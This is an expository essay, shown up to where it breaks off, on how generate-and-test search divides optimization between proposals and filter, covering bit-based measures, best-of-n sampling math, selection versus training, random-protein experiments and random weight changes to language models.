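# Generate-and-test search: how much of the optimization lies in the proposals and how much in the filter

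## What is generate-and-test, and how is the narrowness of a target measured?

Generate-and-test, also called sample-then-select, is a search method in which one part produces candidates, such as plans, designs, hypotheses or answers, and another tests them and keeps those that pass. Its simplest form is brute-force search, such as finding the divisors of a number by trying every smaller number in turn. Evolution works in much the same way, since mutation supplies variants and unequal survival thins them out. Philosophers and psychologists since the nineteenth century have described inventive thinking in similar terms.

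A generate-and-test system draws candidates from a *proposal distribution*, which gives the probability of producing each possible candidate before any testing. The *filter* then accepts, rejects or ranks them. It can be a human judge, checking software or natural selection. The *target* is the set of candidates that count as success, and the *hit rate* is the probability that a single draw from the proposal distribution lands in it. When such a system arrives at something very precise, both the proposals and the filter may have contributed, and people have long disagreed about how much each contributes.

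In *Worse Than Random*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a push-button lock with 20 numbers and a four-step combination. Only one of the 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 160,000 possible combinations opens it. Pressing buttons at random gives a uniform proposal distribution. The lock's mechanism is the filter, the working combination is the target, and the hit rate is 1 in 160,000. Someone who fails learns only that the combination they tried is wrong. In *Universal Selection Theory*, Cziko (1995) describes the same problem for a thief with a stolen bank card, who can do no better than work through the 10,000 possible PINs, because a near miss looks the same as any other wrong guess.

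A search can fail even with a perfect filter. Yudkowsky also considers a procedure that enters 0-0-0-0, finds the lock still closed, and keeps entering 0-0-0-0 forever. This procedure lacks *coverage*, the extent to which a proposal distribution gives usable probability to the candidates that matter. Smaller gaps in coverage can also make a search fail. For example, a person who never presses the same button twice in a row will never open a lock set to 7-7-3-1.

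The lock's mechanism is never wrong, but most filters sometimes are. One measure of a filter's quality is its *likelihood ratio*, the probability that it accepts a right candidate divided by the probability that it accepts a wrong one. An examiner who passes 90 per cent of right answers and 9 per cent of wrong ones has a likelihood ratio of 10.

Filters also differ in their output. The lock accepts or rejects each combination, so a search can end with nothing. Other filters rank candidates. In *best-of-n*, the system draws n candidates and keeps the one the filter ranks highest, so it always returns a candidate, though it may be a poor one. Yudkowsky mentions a search of roughly this kind, random-restart hill-climbing, which climbs from many random starting points and returns the best peak it has found when time runs out. The lock would become a ranking filter if it displayed how many of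 the four numbers were right. A hundred random draws have only a 1 in 1,600 chance of including the combination that opens the lock, but about three times in four, best-of-100 would return a combination with at least two numbers right.

### Counting in bits

Getting two numbers right is easier than getting all four, and the difference is usually measured in bits. One bit of narrowing cuts a set of possibilities in half. Going from 160,000 combinations to one takes about 17.3 halvings, the base-two logarithm of 160,000, and each of the four steps accounts for about 4.3 of them.

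Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, turns this into a general measure. It needs two ingredients: a preference ordering over outcomes, and a way of measuring how much of the space of possible outcomes any given set takes up. For a finite space, counting will do. Take the outcome that the system reached, add up all the outcomes that are at least as good, and divide by the size of the whole space. The *optimization power* is the negative base-two logarithm of that share:

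optimization power of x = −log₂ (share of the space that is at least as good as x)

A one-in-a-million result comes to 19.9 bits. The second best of eight outcomes comes to 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good and 2/8 is a quarter. For the lock with the display, where more right numbers is better, the arithmetic goes like this:

| Numbers right | Combinations at least as good | Bits |
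|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 29,679 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2,243 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 77 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 17.3 |

The size of the target matters as much as the size of the space. Many dial locks tolerate an error of two in either direction. If the 20 numbers sat around a dial with that tolerance, five of them would work at each step. The lock would then open for 625 combinations instead of one, and finding any of them would be worth exactly 8 bits.

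A related quantity, *KL divergence*, applies to whole probability distributions instead of single outcomes, and measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, averaged under the new distribution. For someone who began by pressing buttons at random and now always enters the right combination, the KL divergence is again 17.3 bits.

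### The baseline behind the number

Each of these figures depends on both the outcome and a *reference measure*, the baseline distribution used to measure how improbable a result is. The table uses a uniform baseline, in which every combination counts equally. Suppose a burglar finds a slip of paper with the first three numbers on it. Only 20 combinations remain, and relative to those, opening the lock counts as only 4.3 bits. The outcome is the same as before, but the baseline now includes the 13 bits of information from the slip.

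The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby made this point half a century before Yudkowsky. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), he describes choosing Green over Brown, the only two plumbers he knows, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then selects the same plumber by finding Green's number among 50,000 others in a telephone directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the measure depends on the baseline. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the baseline is a prior measure of how probable each outcome would be without optimization, so the number of bits expresses how surprising the result would be on that assumption. He adds that people tend to assume a baseline without noticing. A solution that seems obvious to a human seems to count for little, even if a chimpanzee would have great trouble finding it, because the human mind finds it without felt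 effort and so treats it as probable from the start.

How to choose the baseline is less clear. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later attempt to make the idea more rigorous, uses a default distribution, which describes what one would expect to happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. One commenter pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the measure has to reflect the surroundings, and argued that finding the right default distribution is then practically the whole problem. Another worried that an observer who knew everything about a system would never be surprised by it, and so would never find any optimization there. The reply was that the baseline assumes no optimizer is present, whatever the observer knows. That seems right as a reading of Yudkowsky, but it doesn't solve the taco problem, since somebody still has to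 specify what the world would look like without the optimizer.

The measure has other limits that are worth knowing before putting weight on it.

- It uses only the order of outcomes. The second best of three gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to bring in the sizes of the differences, and finds that one natural way of doing so lets a single terrible outcome, even one with no chance of occurring, drag the figure down as far as one likes.
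- It leaves out effort. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that the formula contains no reference to the number of trials. A lock-picker who succeeds on the third attempt and one who succeeds on the 150,000th both score 17.3 bits, though the price they paid was very different.
- A high score is not automatically evidence that an optimizer was at work. Another commenter gave the case where any optimizer around would be sure to achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result then counts against there being one, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

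The choice of baseline is the limitation that matters most when dividing credit between the proposals and the filter. If the baseline is the system's own proposal distribution, the figure leaves out any knowledge that went into the proposals, and all the remaining bits appear to come from the filter. With a uniform baseline, the burglar's slip of paper counts for 13 bits. Two people who agree on every fact about a search can therefore still divide the credit differently if they use different baselines.

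### From Ashby to babble and prune

Ashby's plumber appears in a paper about building machines that solve problems too hard for their designers. Ashby starts from the remark that any random sequence, if long enough, contains all the answers. A child doodling might write down a correct trigonometric equation. By Ashby's calculation, if the left and right turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air are read as a binary code, they spell out one such equation over a hundred thousand times a second. The child is not a mathematician, because he will just as readily doodle a false equation. As he learns some mathematics, he becomes less productive and more selective. Ashby argues similarly that new ideas are easy to produce, even with a kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube, and that genius deserves admiration for "the discrimination with which the possibilities are winnowed".

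Ashby's design is therefore a random source joined to a device that selects. He had already built a small machine of this kind, the Homeostat, from four boxes of electrical components that acted on one another. Whenever its four needles strayed from the centre, the machine tried new internal settings from a stock of about 300,000 random combinations until it found one that held them there. Ashby had chosen the condition the needles should meet without foreseeing which settings would meet it. Although the paper argues very strongly for selection, its second half is about ways to shrink the set of candidates that go into the filter, because picking blindly from everything possible would take far too long on any serious problem.

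Four years later the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell proposed a theory of creative thought called "blind variation and selective retention". In this theory, the mind produces thought trials without knowing in advance which will work, tests them, and retains the ones that do. Campbell, as quoted by Cziko, called the process "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". He held this general view for the rest of his career, and a late paper, Bickhard and Campbell's *Variations in Variation and Selection*, presents variation and selection as the form of explanation best suited to cases where one thing fits another.

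Dean Keith Simonton is the psychologist who has since done most to develop the theory. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) traces the theory from Alexander Bain in 1855 through Ernst Mach and Henri Poincaré. Bain wrote before Darwin had published his theory, and Darwin bought Bain's book while working on the *Origin of Species* but never read it. Simonton also corrects a misunderstanding he had helped to spread, that Campbell required blind variations to be random. Campbell never defined blindness exactly. He gave examples and a few criteria, and later tried replacing "blind" with "unjustified".

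Generating and testing have since been given other names. In January 2018 a blogger writing as alkjash published posts called *Babble* and *Prune* on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and artificial intelligence, and the terms caught on there. LessWrong's *Babble and Prune* page lists "Artist and Critic" and "Generator and Discriminator" as equivalents, and describes the two activities as separate, complementary skills. This view is more even-handed than that of Ashby, who thought generating hardly deserved admiration.

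### The claim that selection does the work

Yudkowsky agrees with Ashby. *Worse Than Random* argues that the power of natural selection "comes from the selection part, not the mutation part". The argument starts from the measure of optimization power. Random tries alone take about 4,096 attempts to produce something that looks like 12 bits of optimization, and about 10³⁰ for 100 bits. Mutation is random, so whatever explains evolution's direction must lie in what survives.

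One of the first commenters joked that, by the same reasoning, the power of an internal combustion engine comes from the fuel. Neither the engine nor the fuel does anything without the other, so it is unclear what it would mean to attribute all the power to one of them.

The thesis also comes close to merging the claim that randomness as such adds nothing to a search with the much stronger claim that the proposals add nothing. The second claim is stronger because a proposal distribution need not be uniform. The burglar with the slip of paper can press the fourth button at random and still propose far better candidates than a stranger would. Yudkowsky's discussion of hill-climbing allows for this. A hill-climber tries only candidates close to the best one it has so far, which he describes as an enormous narrowing of the distribution that uses the knowledge that good points tend to have good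 neighbours. That knowledge shapes the proposals before they are tested. His case against randomness can therefore succeed completely and still leave open how much the proposals contributed to the result.

How the optimization divides between proposals and filter matters for minds as well as for evolution. *Noise* is variation in a system's processing that carries no information about the target, and human thinking seems to have plenty of it. If the filter supplies nearly all the precision, a mind that generates ideas half at random might still hit a very narrow target, given time and good judgement. But the same noisy processing also produces its judgement, so the mind may sometimes keep the wrong candidate.

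It also affects where to look for a system's goals. In the lock example, the goal seems to lie in the mechanism, which determines which combination counts as success, since the buttons are pressed at random. For a person or an animal, nothing specifies success so clearly. Yudkowsky's measure requires a preference ordering, and he writes that when the ordering is unknown, an observer has to use some of the evidence from the system's behavior to infer it. But that behavior depends on the system's proposals as well as its filter. A mind that never has a certain kind of idea can behave exactly like one that has it and always rejects it.

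## How much precision can a filter add, and what does it cost?

Suppose a system draws candidates one at a time until one passes a filter as reliable as the lock's mechanism. Its output is certain to lie in the target. We still need to work out how far the filter has narrowed the proposals and how many draws this takes.

Write p for the hit rate. Before filtering, the candidates in the target had a combined probability of p, and afterwards they have a combined probability of 1. The filter treats them all alike, so each becomes 1/p times as likely as it was. Because this ratio is the same for every candidate that can still come out, the KL divergence is simply its logarithm:

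KL divergence of the output from the proposals = log₂(1/p) bits

For someone pressing the lock's buttons at random, that gives 17.3 bits. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for a language model that keeps generating answers until one reaches a set score, a procedure called rewind-and-repeat.

Such a filter does not change the relative odds of the combinations inside the target. If one working combination was twice as likely as another before filtering, it still is afterwards.

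Let m be the average number of draws. The system always makes a first draw. With probability 1 − p that draw misses, and the system is back where it started, with m more draws to go on average. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. The precision gained, in bits, is therefore the base-two logarithm of the average number of draws.

When the hit rate is unknown, the number of draws in a single run gives an estimate of the precision. Beirami and colleagues show that if the first success comes on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals the KL divergence on average. The sum is in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A lock-picker who succeeds on the third attempt gets an estimate of 2.2 bits, and one who succeeds on the 150,000th gets 18.0. The true value is 17.3 bits, so a single run gives an unreliable estimate, but the estimates average to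 the true value over many runs.

That spread matters for anyone with a limited number of tries. The chance that n draws all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−np) when p is small. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to show when sampling is bound to fail. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, with n = 1/p draws, and about 95 per cent with three times as many. On the lock, random pressing has a 50 per cent chance of success after about 111,000 tries, 63 per cent after 160,000 and 95 per cent after 480,000.

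However good a filter is, it can only choose among the candidates it receives, so it can succeed only if at least one of them is in the target. If a single draw has probability p of being in the target, the chance that n draws include a member of the target is at most n × p. Filtering n draws therefore makes success at most n times as likely as it is with a single draw, a gain of at most log₂ n bits.

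### Keeping the best of n

A system that must answer after a fixed number of draws can use best-of-n. To measure how much this narrows the proposals, we can give each candidate a percentile, the share of the proposal distribution that scores below it. If scores are continuous, so that ties never happen, a random draw's percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a percentile below t only when all n draws do, which has probability tⁿ. Its percentile therefore has density n·tⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw.

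The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·tⁿ⁻¹) over possible winners. This equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln t, and for the best of n draws the average of ln t is −1/n. So:

KL divergence of best-of-n from the proposals = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

For n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits.

Beirami and colleagues showed that for discrete outputs this formula is only an upper bound, and that the true KL divergence can be far lower. Researchers working on language models had used the formula for years as if it always held. If a model has two equally likely outputs and one is better, best-of-n soon returns the better one almost every time as n grows. The KL divergence can never exceed 1 bit, but the formula keeps growing with n and gives 8.5 bits at n = 1,000. The gap is smaller for the lock that displays how many numbers are right. For best-of-100 the formula gives 5.2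 bits, and the true figure is about 4.5, because thousands of combinations share each of the lower scores.

The formula is accurate as long as the same output is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws. This is usually true of long answers from a language model, but often not of short factual ones. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 9B, a small model from Google, for the capital of France, the formula was already far from the true value with about 20 draws. In another example, a model has five possible outputs, and the best of them has a probability of only 1 in 10,000. The KL divergence levels off early and rises again only when n reaches about 10,000 and the best output starts to appear.

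Best-of-n also has a simple *win rate*, the chance that its output beats a fresh draw from the same proposals. The fresh draw and the n original draws are all equally likely to be the best, so the fresh draw wins one time in n + 1. The win rate is therefore n/(n + 1), which is 99.9 per cent for n = 1,000, or a little less if ties are possible.

A system that waits for a candidate from the top thousandth also makes 1,000 draws on average, but its output moves by 10.0 bits, compared with 8.5 for best-of-1,000, and it beats a fresh draw 99.95 per cent of the time. It does better because it keeps drawing until it finds such a candidate, whereas best-of-1,000 always stops at 1,000 draws, and in about 37 per cent of runs it hasn't seen anything from the top thousandth by then. Beirami and colleagues find waiting more effective at raising the score for a given amount of computing. They still prefer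 best-of-n for some purposes, because they want a model's output to stay close to what the model would have produced anyway, and best-of-n achieves a higher win rate for the same KL divergence.

### Why the winner scores more than 8.5 bits

Optimization power gives a higher figure for the same winner. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the optimization power of an action as the average optimization power of the outcomes it might lead to. The same definition works for best-of-n, with the proposal distribution as the baseline. A candidate at percentile t then scores −ln(1 − t) nats, and the score of a single random draw follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. When n of these scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the lowest averages 1/n, the gap from there to the next averages 1/(n − 1), and so on up to the last gap, which averages 1. The winner's average score is the sum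 of these terms, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or the nth harmonic number. For n = 1,000 it is 7.5 nats, or 10.8 bits.

| Candidates drawn | KL divergence (bits) | Average optimization power of the winner (bits) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 18.5 | 20.8 | 99.9999% |

The first row explains most of the difference. With one draw there is no selection, so the KL divergence is zero, but optimization power still averages 1.4 bits because it counts whatever candidates the draw happens to beat. KL divergence measures how much the procedure changed the odds, while optimization power measures how good the result was, including the part due to luck. A single winner can score 30 bits by chance, but best-of-1,000 never makes any candidate more than 1,000 times likelier than it was.

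One commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested correcting for luck by subtracting the average score that the outcomes would get if the system's own output distribution were the baseline. With continuous scores, that average is always 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). Best-of-1,000 then scores 9.4 bits and a single draw scores zero, as it should. This measure still differs from the KL divergence, because it counts all outcomes at least as good as the one obtained instead of that outcome alone.

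Another proposal from the forum discussions measures a mind's power without using bits. An observer who knows how a choice ranks among the alternatives can estimate how many random options the chooser would have had to generate, keeping the best, to make that choice likely. For a choice at percentile t, the likelihood of n is n·tⁿ⁻¹, which is greatest at n = −1/ln t. A choice at the 99.9th percentile is therefore best explained by about 1,000 options. This has the advantage of measuring power and search effort in the same unit, the number of options generated, although the mind need not have searched that way. With only one choice to go on, an n of 300 or 2,500 still has more than half the likelihood of the best estimate, so the observer would need many choices to estimate n precisely.

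### The general law

So far every candidate in the target has counted equally as a success. Sometimes a system should produce some successes more often than others, and the target is then a distribution. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives how many draws are needed in this case. Importance sampling estimates an average under a target distribution by taking draws from a proposal distribution, weighting each draw by how much more likely it is under the target than under the proposal, and then averaging.

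Let D be the KL divergence, in nats, of the target distribution from the proposals. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that about e^D draws are necessary and sufficient for this, provided that the logarithms of the weights don't vary too much around their average. When the target is a plain set, D is ln(1/p), so e^D is 1/p, as in the simple case above.

The threshold is sharp only on a logarithmic scale. Suppose runs of 100 flips of a fair coin have to stand in for runs of a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. D is then 36.8 nats, so the threshold e^D is about 10¹⁶ runs. The logarithms of the weights typically vary by about 6.6 nats, which blurs the threshold by a factor of several hundred in each direction, though this factor is small compared with 10¹⁶. Beh and colleagues later showed that, within this blurred region, the estimate becomes reliable exactly when the weight of a typical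 candidate from the target is negligible compared with the number of draws.

The size of the space does not appear in the law. Chatterjee and Diaconis give the example of paths across a square grid from one corner to the opposite one, moving only up or right. A 100-by-100 grid has about 10⁵⁹ such paths, and the target distribution makes them all equally likely. Each proposal is made by tossing a coin at every step until the path reaches an edge, after which the rest of the path is forced. This already produces nearly the right distribution, so e^D is between 4 and 5 for this grid and a modest sample is enough.

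Reaching a target can be much easier than reproducing its distribution. Beh and colleagues prove that the hit rate is always at least e^(−D), so proposals close to the target distribution will hit the target often. But proposals can also hit it often without being close to that distribution. Someone who knows only one of the dial lock's 625 working combinations, and always enters it, succeeds every time, but no number of draws from this person would reveal the other 624.

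The same weights can also be used to select a single candidate. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a version of best-of-n that picks one of the n draws at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. As n grows, the distribution of its output approaches a target distribution that favours high scores, and the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The strength of the weighting toward high scores is adjustable, and stronger weighting requires more draws. If only the single best output is acceptable, n has to exceed 1 divided by that output's probability, as with the lock.

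### The exponential price

Each additional bit doubles the number of random tries needed. A computer can make the 4,096 tries for 12 bits almost instantly. At a billion tries a second, the 10³⁰ or so for 100 bits would take about 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster would add only about 20 bits to what random search can reach in a given time.

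This makes selection very effective for small gains but impractical for large ones. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives examples from WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. Choosing the best of four answers, which moves the output by at most 0.9 bits, was enough for people to prefer the results by a significant margin. Choosing the best of 64, which moves it by no more than 4.6 bits, did better than a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because it visited many more websites. But to move the output by 10 nats, or 14.4 bits, OpenAI would have had to choose from about 60,000 answers. Reinforcement learning could move it that far because it changes the model that generates the answers, and in OpenAI's summarization experiments it typically did so before the imperfect filter began to make the results worse.

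The search would also need fewer tries if the filter could test the parts of a candidate separately. A lock that clicked whenever one of its four numbers was right would take about 20 random presses per number, or 80 in all, instead of 160,000 full combinations. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* compares choosing symbol by symbol with choosing among whole sequences, and shows that the second method becomes less and less efficient as the sequences get longer. The result assumes that each symbol contributes independently to the score, which the paper acknowledges is not true of real text.

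In hiring, the candidates already exist and the supply can run out. Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, imagines looking for collaborators on a very hard project, such as terraforming Mars. Requiring above-median mathematical skill takes one bit of selection. Also requiring above-median writing brings the total to about two bits, or somewhat less in practice because the two skills tend to go together. Finding someone in the top 1/32 at writing takes five bits, and finding a one-in-a-million specialist takes about 20. With about 10 billion people in the world, testing everyone yields only about 34 bits, which is enough to find the best person who exists but no one better.

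Wentworth contrasts selection with training. Teaching two independent skills takes the sum of the times for each, so training time should grow roughly in proportion to the number of skills, while the effort of selection multiplies with each added skill. He also suggests why schools and companies nevertheless seem to select more than they train. Systematic training requires a test to show whether it is working, and anyone who has such a test can use it to select people instead. That is probably less work than developing a training programme, as long as the job needs only a few bits of selection.

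A commenter rejected the premise, arguing that selection is easy to carry out in parallel while training usually takes individual attention. The commenter added that most people rule themselves out, so a recruiter never has to consider 99.999 per cent of them, and those who remain can compete among themselves for the first dozen rounds. This is a good objection to the claim about how much effort selection takes, since by the commenter's figure self-selection gives the recruiter nearly 17 bits without any work. It is a much weaker objection to the limit on how many bits selection can supply, because the people who rule themselves out are part of the same 10 billion, and self-selection uses up half of the available bits before the recruiter starts. The commenter later softened the claim, saying that both selection and training can run in parallel and that selection just takes fewer resources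 in nearly every case.

Wentworth's argument seems weaker on the alternative, which is training. Linear growth helps only if somebody knows how to teach the skill, and he concedes that most institutions don't know how to train well. A later review of the post noted that training programmes in Wentworth's own community seemed to have worked mostly by selection. The reviewer suggested selecting for the one trait that is hard to find and training the rest. This makes sense in terms of bits, because it uses the limited bits on what nothing else can provide.

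### Specifying a target and reaching it

The search grows exponentially with the filter's precision, but the filter itself may be easy to build. A locksmith can narrow the target by adding a fifth number to a lock's combination. This takes one more part and multiplies the work of a burglar guessing at random by 20. With 23 numbers, the lock would have a 99-bit target, and its mechanism would still be less than six times as long as the original. It would recognise the right combination as reliably as before, but a burglar without any hints would never find it.

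A filter can specify an arbitrarily narrow target, but the number of draws limits how far selection can narrow the results. If a burglar opens a 99-bit lock within 1,000 tries, selection can account for about 10 of the 99 bits. Unless he was extraordinarily lucky, the other 89 came from his choice of which combinations to try.

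## What do the proposals contribute, and how should the credit be divided?

The burglar with the 99-bit lock succeeded mostly because he tried the right combinations. Proposals can also limit a search, because the filter can't accept a good candidate that is never proposed. Two searches with the same filter can therefore get very different results.

An experiment on proteins shows this directly. An SH3 domain is a small module, found in many natural proteins, that binds certain short chains of amino acids. *Comparison of the Frequency of Functional SH3 Domains* describes two libraries of such domains, each with up to about 10¹¹ different sequences. Both libraries had random amino acids at 28 positions, but chosen from different sets. The experimenters put both through the same test, keeping whatever bound to one particular short chain. Working domains had become more common in the first library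 after three rounds, but not in the second even after five. The second library may have contained a few working domains too rare to detect, but since the test was the same, the difference must come from the proposals.

Whatever raises a system's hit rate often also causes gaps in its coverage, because probabilities have to add up to 1 and the system can make some candidates likelier only by making others less likely. The person who never presses the same button twice in a row has 20 × 19 × 19 × 19 = 137,180 combinations to choose from. If the lock's combination is one of these, the habit improves the hit rate from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 137,180, a gain of 0.2 bits. The person will never find any of the other 14 per cent of combinations, such as 7-7-3-1, however many draws they make.

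A system that learns its proposals from examples tends to inherit the gaps in those examples. In *Identifying the limits of protein evolution*, an article from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, Isakova, one of the researchers, warns that neural networks that predict which proteins will work are limited by the data people give them, which come from sequences we already know. Early evolution also seems to have needed a wider range of proposals than mutating one sequence could supply. Isakova's simulations suggest that mutations of a single first sequence could not have produced the earliest proteins in the time available, so small pieces of DNA must have shuffled and recombined.

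### The accounting identity

To measure what the proposals contribute, let u be the target's share of the reference measure and p the hit rate of the proposals. With a filter that makes no mistakes and a system that keeps drawing until something passes, the bits add up like this:

log₂(1/u) = log₂(p/u) + log₂(1/p)

The left side is the total number of bits needed to hit the target, measured against the baseline. The first term on the right is the number of bits by which the proposals raise the hit rate above the baseline, and the second is the number of bits the filter supplies. The equation always holds because p cancels.

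Suppose a target has a share of 2⁻⁴⁰ under the reference measure, and each proposal hits it with probability 2⁻¹⁰. Of the 40 bits of optimization, 30 then come from the proposals and 10 from the filter. The search takes 1,024 draws on average, whereas sampling from the reference measure would take about 1.1 trillion.

If the system can make only 100 draws, it succeeds 9.3 per cent of the time. The filter then makes success 95 times as likely as with a single draw, which is worth 6.6 bits and brings the total to 36.6 bits instead of 40. While success remains unlikely, doubling the number of draws has almost the same effect as doubling the hit rate, so someone improving such a search can choose whichever takes fewer resources.

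The proposals' term can also be negative. If a system proposes the target less often than the baseline would, the filter has to reject more candidates to find it. In the extreme case, a procedure that enters 0-0-0-0 forever has a hit rate of zero unless that is the combination, and no filter can compensate.

The identity also addresses a commenter's comparison of selection to the fuel in an engine. An engine does nothing without fuel, but each half of a search can do something by itself. In the example, the proposals would succeed once in 1,024 tries without a filter, and the filter would succeed after about a trillion tries with uninformed proposals. The two contributions multiply, so their logarithms add, and it makes sense to ask how large each one is.

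But the filter's 10 bits depend on the proposals as well as the filter. The same filter would supply 40 bits if the system drew candidates from the reference measure, and none if the system always proposed a right candidate, though it would recognise the target equally well in each case. The filter's term measures how much of the optimization the proposals leave undone, so a large term can mean that the proposals were poor.

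### Proteins from random sequences

Only experiments can show how large the two terms are in a real search. In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001), Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak ran a search whose proposals contained almost no knowledge. They started with 6 × 10¹² proteins, each containing 80 amino acids in random order, to find out whether any would bind to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells.

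Each protein was attached at one end to the messenger RNA that encoded it, so the experimenters could copy the proteins that bound ATP without identifying them first. They passed the mixture over a column with ATP fixed to it, kept what stuck, made more of it and repeated the process. After eight rounds, 6.2 per cent of the mixture bound to the column, according to *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001). The binders included four new proteins that seemed unrelated to one another or to any known protein.

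From this result Keefe and Szostak estimated that about 1 in 10¹¹ random chains of this length can perform any given task of this kind, an improbability of 36.5 bits. At this rate the original mixture should have contained about 60 binders, so most of them were presumably lost along the way. Counting only the four that survived gives a rate of 1 in 1.5 trillion, or 40.4 bits. The fifteenfold difference in the hit rate changes the number of bits by only about a tenth.

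There are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible chains of 80 amino acids, so the experiment sampled only a tiny fraction of them. It worked because the number of draws a search needs depends on the fraction of proposals that meet the target, not on how many possibilities there are. If 1 chain in 10¹¹ binds ATP, then about 10⁹³ different chains do.

The test was also fairly weak. Binders went from 1 in 10¹¹ to 6.2 per cent over eight rounds, a gain of about 32.5 bits, or about 4 bits per round. On average, each round made binders about 17 times as common relative to everything else. The experimenters got a very precise result by copying the survivors and testing them again.

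If the baseline is a random chain of 80 amino acids, the proposals contributed almost nothing and the filter supplied nearly all the bits of optimization. This is about as close as an experiment can come to Ashby's design of a random source joined to a device that selects. Szostak told the magazine of the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, in *Close to a miracle*, that "getting function from randomness is hard", and even a modest biochemical task took trillions of candidates.

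This estimate may not hold for proteins alone because, as Brem points out, the proteins from the first eight rounds appear to have used their attached RNA to bind ATP. Without their RNA, 10¹¹ chains might not include even one that works. The true hit rate could therefore be lower, in which case the filter would have to supply more than 36.5 bits.

The hit rate also depends on what counts as success. Keefe and Szostak mutated their survivors and selected again, and one of the resulting proteins, 18-19, bound ATP tightly. But *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* reports that 18-19 needs a high concentration of ATP to stay folded and dissolved, whereas many natural proteins stay folded and dissolved without the molecule they bind. The experiment selected only for binding. If it had also required stability without ATP, fewer random chains would have qualified.

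Other experimenters have started with better proposals. *Selection and evolution of enzymes* describes new RNA-joining enzymes selected from a large library. The abstract emphasises that the test required no knowledge of how the reaction works, because it checked only whether a protein made the product. But the library was built on the scaffold of a zinc finger, a compact natural protein structure, so the experimenters were drawing candidates from a region where evolution had already produced something that folds. Measuring how many bits the scaffold contributed would require running the same selection on completely random chains and comparing the hit rates.

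### Random changes to a trained network

At the other extreme, some searches have such good proposals that little filtering is needed. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola found examples in language models. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. *Pretraining* sets the weights by training the model to predict enormous amounts of text, and developers then usually adapt the model to particular tasks through further gradual training. Gan and Isola replaced this second stage with guessing. They added a small random number to each weight, tested the altered model on a task, and repeated this with new random numbers.

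They define the *solution density* as the probability that a random change improves the model's score by at least some margin m:

solution density = probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m

Here θ stands for the original weights, ε for the random change and s for the score. Gan and Isola describe the density as the hit rate of random guessing. They measured it in models from the Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. For each model they made 500 random changes and recorded how many of the altered models did at least as well as the original. The tasks included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

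The table shows what these densities leave for a filter to do, with the protein experiment for comparison.

| Search | Hit rate | Bits left for the filter | Average draws to one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATP binding, random proteins | 1 in 10¹¹ | 36.5 | 10¹¹ |
| GSM8K, smallest model | about 0% | more than 7 | more than 150 |
| GSM8K, largest model | 64% | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Countdown, smallest model | 8% | 3.6 | 12.5 |
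| Countdown, largest model | 60% | 0.7 | 1.7 |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a change counts as a success even if the altered model only equals the original. If the random numbers had no real effect on a model, its altered copies would still match or beat it about half the time. The percentages could therefore rise with model size partly because larger models tolerate random changes better. However, Gan and Isola also measured the share of changes that improved the score by a set margin, such as 5 per cent, and that share rose steadily with model size too.

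To test whether guessing could replace ordinary training, researchers made 5,000 altered copies of a model, scored each on 200 practice problems, kept the best 50, and had those vote on the answers to new problems. Keeping 50 of 5,000 takes about 6.6 bits of selection. On Countdown, the method raised the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, from 65 to 85 per cent. Three standard training methods that used the same amount of computing for training reached 69 to 71 per cent.

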